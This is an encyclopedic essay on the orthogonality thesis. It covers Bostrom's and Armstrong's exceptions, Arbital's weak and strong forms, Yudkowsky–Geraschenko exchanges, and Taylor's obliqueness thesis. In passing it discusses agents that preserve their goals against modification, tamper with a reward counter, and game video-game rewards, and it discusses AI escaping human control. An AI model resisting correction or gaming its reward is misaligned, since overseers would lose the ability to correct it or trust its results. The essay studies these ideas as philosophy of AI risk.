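# Goals that high intelligence cannot stably coexist with

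## The orthogonality thesis and the exceptions its defenders state

The orthogonality thesis, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave this standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means, as a person may want money in order to travel. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), on which each point represents a possible agent. His examples include agents that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or, in what has become the field's stock example, to make as many paperclips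 as possible.

The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's narrow use of "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Some philosophers use "rationality" for something richer. Bostrom borrows an example from one of them, Derek Parfit, who imagines a hedonist who cares about future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his indifference and so count as highly intelligent. This definition also keeps the thesis independent of disputes about objective morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and obey, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty for grasping them.

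The orthogonality thesis has roots in David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could keep learning facts indefinitely without the learning alone ever giving it a new motive. Bostrom draws support from Hume's view, but his thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

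People mostly care about the thesis because of its role in arguments about AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it in that context as the claim that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, be averse to power, or have any other particular final goal. The thesis does not give probabilities, though, and Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and final goal may be logically possible but still very hard to produce.

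### What Bostrom and Armstrong set aside

Bostrom attached three constraints, which he called "weak", to the picture of the two axes. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent may only count as having a motivation if the motivation is part of its decision-making process, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a moral code in a file that the program never opens is not one of the program's goals. Minds that can modify themselves may also face a "dynamical" constraint. Bostrom's example is a mind with an "urgent desire to be stupid", which might not stay intelligent for long.

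In this form, the exceptions about memory and integration mainly affect agents with low intelligence and complex goals, and they matter less as intelligence increases. Only the exception about a mind that wants to be stupid limits what a highly intelligent agent can want.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares this passage with its successor in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which drops the word "weak" and calls the constraints "qualifications". The post objects that these qualifications are not small. An agent with finite memory cannot have the innumerable purposes it cannot comprehend, and logic and physics prevent innumerable self-undermining purposes from persisting, so that, strictly speaking, the concessions "defeat the basic point". This objection is fair against the literal wording, but innumerable goals can remain after innumerable exclusions. The post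 itself grants that the goals of possible minds can vary far more than experience with humans and animals suggests, so which goals the thesis excludes matters more than how many.

Stuart Armstrong wrote the fullest early defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), but he conceded more than Bostrom had, writing that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His counterexamples are mostly self-referring goals, which mention the agent's own intelligence, knowledge or beliefs. One agent wants a proof of the Gödel statement that belongs to "the being I would be if I were more intelligent". Another wants to be much less efficient, which in Armstrong's usage means roughly less intelligent. A third wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient.

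A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, his method produces such a sentence mechanically from a specification of the system. A different system can prove that sentence, if only by taking it as an axiom, but that system then has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end.

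Suppose an agent proves theorems in a system F₁ and would use a stronger system F₂ if it became smarter. F₂ is consistent and proves everything F₁ proves. The agent wants to prove the Gödel sentence of F₂.

- If it stays as it is, it fails. Any proof available in F₁ is also available in F₂, and F₂ contains no proof of that sentence.
- If it upgrades itself to F₂, it fails again, because the sentence is now its own Gödel sentence. Meanwhile the phrase "the being I would be if I were more intelligent" has come to mean a still smarter being with a system F₃, so the target has moved up a step.

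Becoming smarter helps with nearly every other goal, but it never lets the agent achieve this one. The result depends on how the goal is worded, because an agent whose goal was to prove one particular sentence, the Gödel sentence of F₂, could succeed by growing past F₂ into a system that proves it. The result also assumes that a single formal system captures what the agent can prove. That assumption suits a theorem-proving program better than minds in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes applications of Gödel's theorems to the philosophy of mind as controversial.

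The goal of proving the Gödel sentence of one's smarter self may not count against the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong allows in a footnote that an agent can hold even a logically impossible goal, such as disproving *modus ponens* (the rule that takes one from "A" and "if A then B" to "B") within classical logic. A capable agent would see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. By that standard, an agent of any intelligence can also want to prove that Gödel sentence, though it will never succeed.

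Wanting to be less efficient is nearly the reverse, since the agent can easily get what it wants, and getting it destroys the intelligence. Armstrong grants that such an agent could start at any level of intelligence but thinks it "won't stay there long", and he doubts that anything with such a wish would have become intelligent in the first place. An agent that wants to impress people who want it less efficient would indirectly end up the same way. The boundary of the exclusion is awkward here, because an agent that simply wants to impress its neighbours, who happen to admire unintelligent machines, has the same reason to impair itself. Its goal does not mention its intelligence, so Armstrong's exclusion does not cover it.

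Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. He therefore defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", so long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. For machines that people might actually build, he aims to show only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, which is a weaker claim.

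### Four things an exception may mean

What goes wrong differs from case to case, and four verdicts on an excepted goal are easy to confuse.

A goal may be *impossible* to combine with high intelligence, meaning that no highly intelligent agent could have it, even briefly. The five-planet goal is close to impossible in this sense, because an agent that cannot consult its goal does not use it to choose its actions.

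A pairing of a goal with high intelligence may be *short-lived*, meaning that the agent can exist but its own actions soon remove either the goal or the intelligence, as with Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid.

An agent that combines high intelligence with a particular goal may be *unreachable*, meaning that it might exist if someone assembled it whole, but no process that builds intelligence, such as evolution, training or self-improvement, would produce it. Armstrong raises this kind of doubt when he questions how an agent that aims to be inefficient could ever have become intelligent.

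A goal may instead be merely *inefficient*, meaning that an agent with that goal can exist, last and come out of some realistic process, but performs worse than an agent with the same resources and a different goal. In comments on Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that agents with more complex goals might have to do at least slightly more work to pursue them. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the thesis, disagree there about how large a loss of efficiency would refute it. Yudkowsky proposes that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, while Christiano had in mind efficiency that approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated.

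The claim that a highly intelligent agent cannot have a particular goal needs something like a proof, and one working example refutes it. A working example doesn't refute the claim that the goal puts such an agent at a disadvantage, which can only be settled by comparing agents.

Armstrong argues only that agents with given goals can exist. His arguments range from idealised agents with unlimited computing power to machines that humans might construct, and he does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". Taken strictly, this claim doesn't require him to exclude a genius who wants to be dull, since that agent is no counterexample if it need only exist for a moment. He excludes it anyway, which suggests that the interesting version of the thesis concerns agents that last.

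### The weak form and the strong form

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because it faces no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal.

A tractable goal is one for which an agent can feasibly work out which actions serve it. Arbital's test supposes that aliens credibly promise people enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. The goal is therefore tractable, and under the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people working for the aliens' money.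 No payment would help people make a certain cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible, because nobody could tell which actions would bring that about. Nor would it help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

Defenders could easily use this condition to dismiss every awkward goal as intractable. Arbital guards against that by counting only the difficulty of finding outward actions. If a paperclip maximiser had special trouble keeping its goal, or designing successors that share it, that would count against the thesis.

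The usual reason for expecting no such trouble is reflective stability, which a goal has if an agent able to change itself would choose to keep it. In Arbital's illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he judges the pill by his present wishes and foresees murders. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If the function counts paperclips, replacing it would lead to fewer paperclips, which the agent's present function rates lower. Bostrom makes the same argument and lists situations in which it fails, including when an agent has a final goal about its own goals, and when storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

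The desire to be stupid may be reflectively stable. A mind with this desire need have no reason to abandon it, but would give up its intelligence to satisfy it. A goal's reflective stability therefore does not guarantee that the mind holding it will stay intelligent.

Arbital concedes that the orthogonality thesis is "not literally, absolutely universal". The thesis does not cover goals that prescribe both a result and the reasoning that leads to it, such as "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips".

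If no intelligent agent can hold some tractable goal, the weak form is false. If an intelligent agent can hold a goal only briefly, or only by using extra resources, that is consistent with the weak form but is evidence against the strong one. A combination of intelligence and goal that is possible but unreachable contradicts neither form, because both concern which designs are possible, not how to reach them. It would still matter a great deal to anyone hoping to build the agent.

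Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, define the strong and weak theses differently. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in *every* environment, and their weak thesis is that more or less any such pair is compatible in *some* environment. The agent with dull-loving neighbours is a problem for the strong thesis only as they define it. They also read Bostrom's repeated "more or less" as a sign that he was describing what one should typically expect to be possible, with the superintelligence that wants to be stupid as his own counterexample.

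### Three kinds of excepted goal

Some goals require the agent to be ignorant or unintelligent. The clearest example is the desire to be stupid. Another is the desire not to find something out, which conflicts with the general usefulness of information in making decisions.

Other goals are too complex for the agent that holds them. The agent could instead have an indirect goal, which points to its content without spelling it out. Christiano's example is wanting "whatever is written in the envelope over there", though he suspects that even the pointer might put the agent at a disadvantage.

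The remaining kind of exception, which neither Bostrom nor Armstrong lists, is a goal defined in terms that an agent would drop as its knowledge improved. A commenter on the Arbital entry asks whether an arbitrarily powerful agent could aim to maximise phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Such a goal belongs to a particular ontology, the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. An agent is in an ontological crisis when it has replaced its ontology but its goal is still defined in the old one.

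Critics disagree about how far these exceptions reach. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts self-referential contradictions among several challenges to the thesis and judges them "far from conclusive". *self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, makes the much broader claim that any powerful agent that aims to change the physical world must value keeping its picture of the world accurate. According to the post, the agent is part of the world, so its picture must include itself, and unless it values accuracy it will corrupt the picture instead of changing the world. A commenter replies that accuracy can be an instrumental goal, because an agent that wants something difficult already has a reason to understand whatever affects it. This reply seems right for goals about the world outside the agent, but it is weaker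 for a goal such as "as many paperclips as my counter registers", which the agent can satisfy by tampering with the counter.

For AI safety, it matters more which goals are exceptions than how many there are. Arbital treats the thesis as a premise for two conclusions: that people could build an AI with good goals, and that an AI built with bad goals would not correct itself. Both conclusions would survive if the exceptions were all like the wish to be stupid. But the goals that people would most like to give a powerful machine have some of the same features as the exceptions. Human values are complex, and words such as "person" and "welfare" belong to an everyday ontology that a much better science might not keep. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for it, concerns the agent's own goals and continued operation.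 Christiano wrote in the same comments that if orthogonality fails, "'human values' seem like a much more likely failure case than 'paperclips'".

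## The view that the exceptions can be set aside

Armstrong and Yudkowsky both concede that high intelligence is not compatible with every goal, but neither thinks this matters much. Armstrong writes that even the weakest version of his thesis "still has nearly all the relevant practical implications". Yudkowsky, on Arbital, describes goals that prescribe a way of thinking as "weird constructions". Their case consists mainly of thought experiments about ordinary goals such as making paperclips. Running the same thought experiments on the excluded goals shows how far the case extends.

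### An idealised designer

Armstrong starts with agents that have unlimited computing power. If something can measure how well the world satisfies a goal, an agent can receive that measurement as a reward, so any method for collecting reward becomes a method for pursuing the goal. AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, collects at least as much reward as any other agent, up to a finite constant, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI. As an alternative, Armstrong imagines a predictor outside the universe that computes the whole future and advises an obedient agent inside it.

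AIXI gives weaker support than it seems to. Arbital notes that AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can only care about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to a goal like making diamonds in the world. An agent of this type that "wants" paperclips really wants a high reading on a paperclip counter. The outside predictor avoids this problem because it predicts the paperclips themselves.

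The next step brings the agent into the real world. Suppose a super-agent of this impossible kind, with goal G, sets out to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve G there. It would find the design that serves G best within real physical limits. The super-agent cannot exist, but its design could, because whether a machine is possible does not depend on who thinks of it. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must believe all of the following about some goal G:

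- No efficient algorithm with goal G could exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and deep knowledge of AI.
- A rich and highly motivated society, human or alien, could not itself achieve G.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursues G.

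He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". To explain why a society might try to build an agent with a repugnant goal, he imagines a truthful, powerful being that promises the society great benefits if it succeeds and destruction if it fails, and guarantees that nobody will ever run the algorithm.

The list is weaker than its length suggests. Armstrong says that the later claims all derive from the first, so they illustrate it without adding evidence. Someone who denies the thesis also needs only one goal for which the claims hold, even a strange one.

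Armstrong's argument for human-level machines relies on people pursuing a far wider range of things as means than as ends. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining the threatened person and the gunman in one program. The "gunman" is a simple routine that measures progress towards the goal G and punishes or erases the rest of the program if there is none. The rest must be intelligent and value its own survival. The whole program would then intelligently pursue G, for any G that the routine can measure.

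### A question-answerer joined to a modest agent

Armstrong's most direct argument about superintelligence uses an Oracle, his name for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would follow from a certain policy. A human-level AI with goal G could use an Oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then pick the one that best achieves G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. Therefore, if superintelligence were compatible with only some goals, nobody could build an Oracle. That would be odd, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and this general skill would have to disappear whenever the goal changed.

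The modest half might never think of the best options, and would then have to ask the Oracle for plans as well as forecasts. Armstrong does not discuss this difficulty, but he says in his closing summary that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must rule out general-purpose planners as well as Oracles. A planner would supply the missing options. He also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to G, check a superintelligence's actions, though he grants that this fails if the superintelligence could fool any such committee.

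*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that tricks of this kind might work even if every superintelligence had benign motives and people merely extracted advice from them for bad ends. Armstrong's informal definition of a goal partly answers this. He says an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that standard the combined system has goal G whatever the Oracle wants. This definition suits questions about danger, but it is less helpful for asking whether one mind could both be superintelligent and care about G.

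Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable where superintelligence has to be produced by some process, such as self-improvement, because the process might not reach every goal. He distinguishes two ways it could fall short. *Incompleteness* means that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* means that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range people have now.

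Armstrong's argument against convergence is strong. If convergence were true, a builder with almost any goal G would fail to make a superintelligence that shared G, even though such a superintelligence is possible. It would fail even if it knew about the convergence and did everything it could to avoid it. Likewise, an AI that improved itself in steps would be unable to keep G. Armstrong also asks why builders who miss their targets should all produce AIs with the same few goals, when accidents could just as well produce a wider range.

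Armstrong admits that the argument works less well against incompleteness, since "it seems more plausible that some types of goals would be unreachable". This matters because he also says that incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, and someone who thinks only a few kinds of goal are incompatible with high intelligence needs only incompleteness to be true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly objects that Armstrong refutes a needlessly strong version of the opposing view. The goals of superintelligences could be strongly correlated, as human motivations are, even if nothing on his lists were impossible.

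### Aliens with money, and Gandhi's pill

Arbital uses the aliens who pay for paperclips both to define a tractable goal and to argue that agents with such goals can exist. A person who works for the aliens has to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. These are questions of fact, and the answers do not depend on why anyone asks, so there could be another mind that answers them just as well and acts on the answers without pay.

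*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the same story about tiny titanium cubes. It argues that someone who must sell cubes to feed a family does not quit after realising that cubes are boring, and that a mind whose calculations about cubes directly control its actions has no more reason to quit. The supplement adds that this does not affect how easy it is to give an AI one goal or another.

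The strong form of the thesis would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a mental defect. A paperclip maximiser might need a blind spot to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, while a superintelligence that made them for money would not. Arbital answers that the maximiser needs no blind spot, because it computes which actions lead to more paperclips, and whether paperclips are worthwhile plays no part in that computation. Arbital responds similarly to the worry that a maximiser without curiosity would neglect physics. The worry assumes that studying physics would lead to more paperclips, and a sufficiently capable maximiser would know that too.

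The payment argument concerns what an agent can do at a given time. Arbital uses Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill to show that the agent would keep the same goal. A sceptic could object that the same reasoning protects false beliefs. Someone who thinks the sky is green expects that they would be mistaken if they came to think it was blue, so they should refuse to change their mind. Arbital replies that an agent that is unsure about the sky will want to look and revise its belief, because it expects this to make its beliefs more accurate. No observation would similarly make a paperclip maximiser want to change its goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips.

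Arbital also cites formal work on "tiling" agents, which can reason about themselves and approve successors that share their goals. By early 2017, researchers had specified fully reflective agents of this kind whose utility function could be chosen freely. Their running time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about, which is far too slow to be practical. Someone who thinks that only agents with nice goals are feasible has to claim that researchers could make these designs efficient for nice goals but not for making paperclips. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that efficient versions exist for any goal.

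*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. If this is correct, Gandhi could take the pill without being instrumentally irrational. But the orthogonality thesis needs only some possible agent to keep its goal, and an agent that always picks the action its present utility function rates highest would refuse the pill, whether or not rationality requires it to.

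### Yudkowsky's carve-outs

The goals Arbital excludes fail for different reasons, and the payment argument doesn't apply to all of them in the same way. Nobody knows how to steer the output of SHA512, the hash function in Arbital's example, and no number of apples is both even and odd. Both difficulties lie in the task, and someone paid to do either one would fail too. These cases therefore aren't evidence that wanting something for its own sake is a handicap.

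The payment argument cannot show that an agent with the goal "make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips" is possible. The aliens can buy the paperclips, but they cannot buy a motive, because whoever works for the money has the wrong one. Arbital excludes all goals that "require cognitive algorithms and not just results", which is a broader category than its paperclip example. "Help people because you care about them" also prescribes a motive that the aliens could not buy, but an agent that cares about people and helps them for that reason easily satisfies it. The exclusion covers both goals, although only the paperclip goal undermines itself.

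### The same arguments applied to the excepted goals

Suppose the aliens now pay a million dollars for every IQ point a person gives up. Most people could work out how to earn the money, for example with drugs or head injuries. The goal of being stupid therefore passes the payment test, and the argument correctly implies that some agent could want stupidity for its own sake and be good at getting it. But the argument doesn't imply that the agent stays intelligent. Paid and unpaid paperclip makers behave alike, but an agent paid to become stupid would behave differently from one that wants stupidity for its own sake, because only the paid agent has a reason to stop while it can still count and spend the money.

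The argument from an idealised designer also fails when the goal is to be stupid. Armstrong infers that the best agent for achieving a goal G would be highly intelligent, but this is reasonable only if intelligence helps with G, and the real-world object most effective at being stupid might be a pebble. A society with a million years to work on it could still write a highly intelligent program that wants to be stupid, but the program could then ruin itself on its first run. Armstrong's list is therefore not a problem for someone who believes that this pairing of intelligence and goal can exist but not last, because none of the claims on the list is about whether it lasts.

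The question-answering construction can seem to work for a desire to remain ignorant. Suppose the modest agent wants never to learn what is in a certain sealed letter. It can use the Oracle to help it avoid finding out, if it words its questions carefully. The answer to "What would happen if I opened the letter?" might reveal the contents, but "Would this action lead to my finding out?" is usually safe to ask.

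Armstrong's conclusion, however, was about the combined system. An Oracle that can accurately answer any question must know what the letter says or be able to work it out. If the goal is that the whole system never finds out, the Oracle threatens the goal from the start. If the goal concerns only the less intelligent part, the system can satisfy it, but the part that remains ignorant is not superintelligent. A builder could make an Oracle that cannot learn about the letter, but it would then be unreliable on every question that depends on the letter. That would hardly matter for one letter, but it would matter a great deal if the agent wanted to remain ignorant of chemistry. The construction fails outright for the goal of being stupid, since the Oracle's best advice might be to disconnect the Oracle.

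In all these failures, success would damage the agent's abilities. Nobody needs to check for this when the goal is making paperclips, but when a goal concerns the agent itself, the arguments need the extra premise that success would not cause such damage. That premise is true of some such goals (never telling a lie, perhaps) and false of others. The failures also can't be identified from a goal's wording. The agent with dull-loving neighbours, which Armstrong's exclusion misses, passes the payment test and still loses its intelligence. This does little harm to the practical case if such circumstances are rare, but the arguments don't establish how rare they are.

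### Whether the exclusions empty the thesis

A defender of the orthogonality thesis who excludes every goal that is incompatible with high intelligence may end up claiming only that intelligent agents can have the goals they can have. Anton Geraschenko develops this objection in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal...* (2016), the Arbital comment that raised the case of phlogiston. Geraschenko asks whether there are arbitrarily powerful agents that have circular preferences, maximise paperclips, maximise phlogiston, cannot reflect on themselves, or share human values.

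An agent with circular preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a trader could drain its money by selling it one swap after another. Some defenders of the thesis told Geraschenko that "goal space" does not include such preferences. He objects that a better understanding of intelligence will probably exclude more goals. If goal space means the goals that present understanding allows, the thesis is probably false. If it means the goals that powerful agents can really have, the thesis is "tautological" and distracts from the useful work of finding out what those goals are.

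Yudkowsky replied that circular preferences would be supported only by the crudest argument for the orthogonality thesis, that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain almost anything, and not by the later arguments, from reflective stability onwards. He also wrote that every argument he knew of that depends on orthogonality still holds without circular preferences: "A friendly one should still exist, a paperclip maximizer should still exist." He thought a phlogiston maximiser was possible if and only if a paperclip maximiser was.

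Geraschenko objected that inferring strange goals from the size of the space of minds was like inferring that some whole number has two different prime factorisations because there are so many numbers. He also argued that Gandhi's pill shows that an agent will try to preserve its preferences, not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that preserved circular preferences would be limited by them.

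The charge of tautology can be answered, because the thesis can be stated without mentioning which goals succeed. It would cover every goal that concerns results, takes a feasible amount of information to describe, and is one people could effectively pursue for pay. A goal that met these conditions but that no powerful agent could keep would then refute the thesis. Arbital accepts such a test when it says that special trouble in preserving a goal would count against the thesis, and Christiano's doubts concern goals that might fail the test.

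Yudkowsky's claim that nothing important depends on the exclusions is less secure. It holds for circular preferences, which nobody wants to give to a machine. But saying that a friendly agent "should still exist" assumes that further understanding would not exclude friendly goals. Geraschenko had put human values on his list because he did not find the thesis a convincing reason to expect powerful agents that share them.

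### Defences and criticisms since 2021

Recent defenders mostly mention the exceptions in passing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take Bostrom's "more or less" to cover paradoxes such as goals that imply reducing one's intelligence, and do not discuss them further. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the thesis for "any compact goal", which excludes goals that are too complex.

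Müller and Cannon object to how people use the thesis. They accept that any level of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends, can go with any goal. But they argue that the fear that AI will escape human control involves *general* intelligence like that of humans, who can reflect on their goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life.

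In reply, Leonard Dung distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still have no reason, given its only goal, to stop making paperclips. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that a superintelligence's goal may be more like a basic human drive such as hunger, which people do not revise, or that humans and machines differ in this respect.

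Dung also answers an argument that seems to add every immoral goal to the exceptions. It combines the views that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that judging an act to be right necessarily motivates one to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards the first view, moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the third. Dung replies that the third view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the view implies that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, not that such a machine is impossible.

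Dung thinks critics would need to show that having certain goals is a precondition for having or learning certain abilities. His positive evidence against this comes from reinforcement learning, where trainers can make a system excel at maximising more or less any reward. Some systems have learned to circle endlessly in a video game because doing so earned points. In a footnote he grants that the thesis has "special counterexamples" and that, in practice, the reward must not be too sparse. He leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also train the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The analogy also depends on the disputed assumption that a system's final goal is whatever its reward function specifies. In a later summary, Dung describes most of his case as a rebuttal of objections, not a direct argument for the thesis.

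There is also a risk that people will treat the restricted thesis as a stronger one. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, quote Armstrong's version with its exclusions and infer that knowing how intelligent an AI is should tell one nothing about its goals. Armstrong's claim that agents with almost any pairing of intelligence and goals can exist does not support this inference. They also report that, among deployed AI systems, more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and they credit this to deliberate safety training, not to intelligence. That explanation is compatible with the thesis, but it also means that capability is currently some guide to behaviour. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often treat the thesis as a stronger claim in this way, and that the defensible claim, that almost any pairing is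 possible, has almost no practical relevance.

That last judgement seems too harsh, because the mere possibility refutes anyone who thinks a superintelligence would automatically be good. But newer critics often accept the possibility and object on other grounds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios of machines with dangerous goals of their own unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but expects it to lose to rivals that value intelligence itself, partly because it must keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of each new theory of the world. The essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage this would be. It also concedes that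 a machine with a stupid goal might win before the disadvantage mattered, and identifies this as the crux.

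## The view that goals and intelligence are entangled throughout

Armstrong and Yudkowsky treat the excepted goals as odd exceptions to the rule that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that agents' goals in general tend to change as they become more intelligent, although different agents need not end up with the same goals. If she is right, intelligence affects ordinary goals too, and the wish to be stupid is just an unusually obvious example.

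Taylor defines her view by rejecting two others. One is strong orthogonality, Arbital's claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. She restates this as a claim that the shortest program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal should be about as long as the shortest program for the intelligence plus the shortest description of the goal. She expects this to fail because some goals can reuse parts of the mind that holds them. For example, a mind that thinks by matching algebraic structures to the world needs little extra code to have goals about those structures. This is only weak evidence against Arbital's wording, because making some goals easier to specify doesn't make the others harder. It matters more for forecasts, since shorter programs may be more likely to arise.

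Diagonality is the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. Taylor formulated it after reading the philosopher Nick Land, who describes a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. She rejects it because the standard theories of ideal agents allow two such agents to disagree forever. In Bayesian theory, an agent starts with a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities, and revises it as evidence comes in, but no evidence will ever correct the part of the prior that concerns untestable propositions. Expected utility theory likewise accepts any utility function.

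The obliqueness thesis is that both claims are false, and that agents do not tend to divide into beliefs that converge as intelligence increases and values that are independent of it. Taylor guesses that values lie about 3 degrees from the diagonal, though she admits she does not know exactly what the angle would measure. A commenter on her post guessed 60 degrees.

### Pressure towards coherent preferences

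An agent's preferences are coherent here if it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is the function's average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences are coherent in this sense if they satisfy a few axioms, one of which rules out circular preferences.

The usual argument for avoiding circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 for each improvement. They start with a cherry and $100. A trader offers them a banana for the cherry and $1, then an apple for the banana and $1, then a cherry for the apple and $1. They accept every offer and end up with a cherry and $97, and after 33 such rounds they have a cherry and $1.

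Taylor argues that this produces a correlation between intelligence and preferences. Maximising expected utility exactly takes far too much computation in a complex world, so less intelligent agents will usually have incoherent preferences. More intelligent agents will notice that they are losing money and become more coherent. It is therefore awkward to combine low intelligence with coherent preferences, or high intelligence with very incoherent ones. She concludes that strong orthogonality is false and that the weak form is in doubt, because incoherence limits how intelligent an agent can be.

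The part about unintelligent agents does little to undermine Arbital's version of the thesis, which is about whether highly intelligent agents can have a given goal. The part about intelligent agents is more relevant, but coherence restricts the form of preferences and puts almost no limit on their content. An agent that wants only paperclips is as coherent as one that wants only staples. This is why Yudkowsky could concede, in his exchange with Geraschenko, that circular preferences are an exception to the thesis and still hold that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

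Becoming coherent can still change what an agent wants. The fruit buyer can repair the cycle by dropping any one of the three preferences. Dropping the preference for cherries over apples makes apples the favourite, dropping apples over bananas makes bananas the favourite, and dropping bananas over cherries makes cherries the favourite. Coherence does not determine which preference to drop, so the result depends on other things, such as which preference was weakest. This is a good example of an oblique change, since more thought alters the goal without leading everyone to the same one. It supports Taylor's view of agents that start out incoherent, as people do, but gives no reason to expect change in an agent built with a coherent utility function.

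The pressure may also be weaker than the money pump suggests. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects and disputes several statements of the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that some available alternative strictly beats. The main test case is agents with incomplete preferences, which neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Even a cycle may be harmless, because what coherence forbids depends on how finely one distinguishes outcomes. Someone who pays $1 for each swap may enjoy swapping, and then a cherry they have just traded for and a cherry they have had all along are different outcomes to them.

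### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor next argues that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and values. She reasons that if content can be moved from an agent's beliefs into its values without changing the behaviour they explain, then intelligence, which clearly affects beliefs, probably affects values too.

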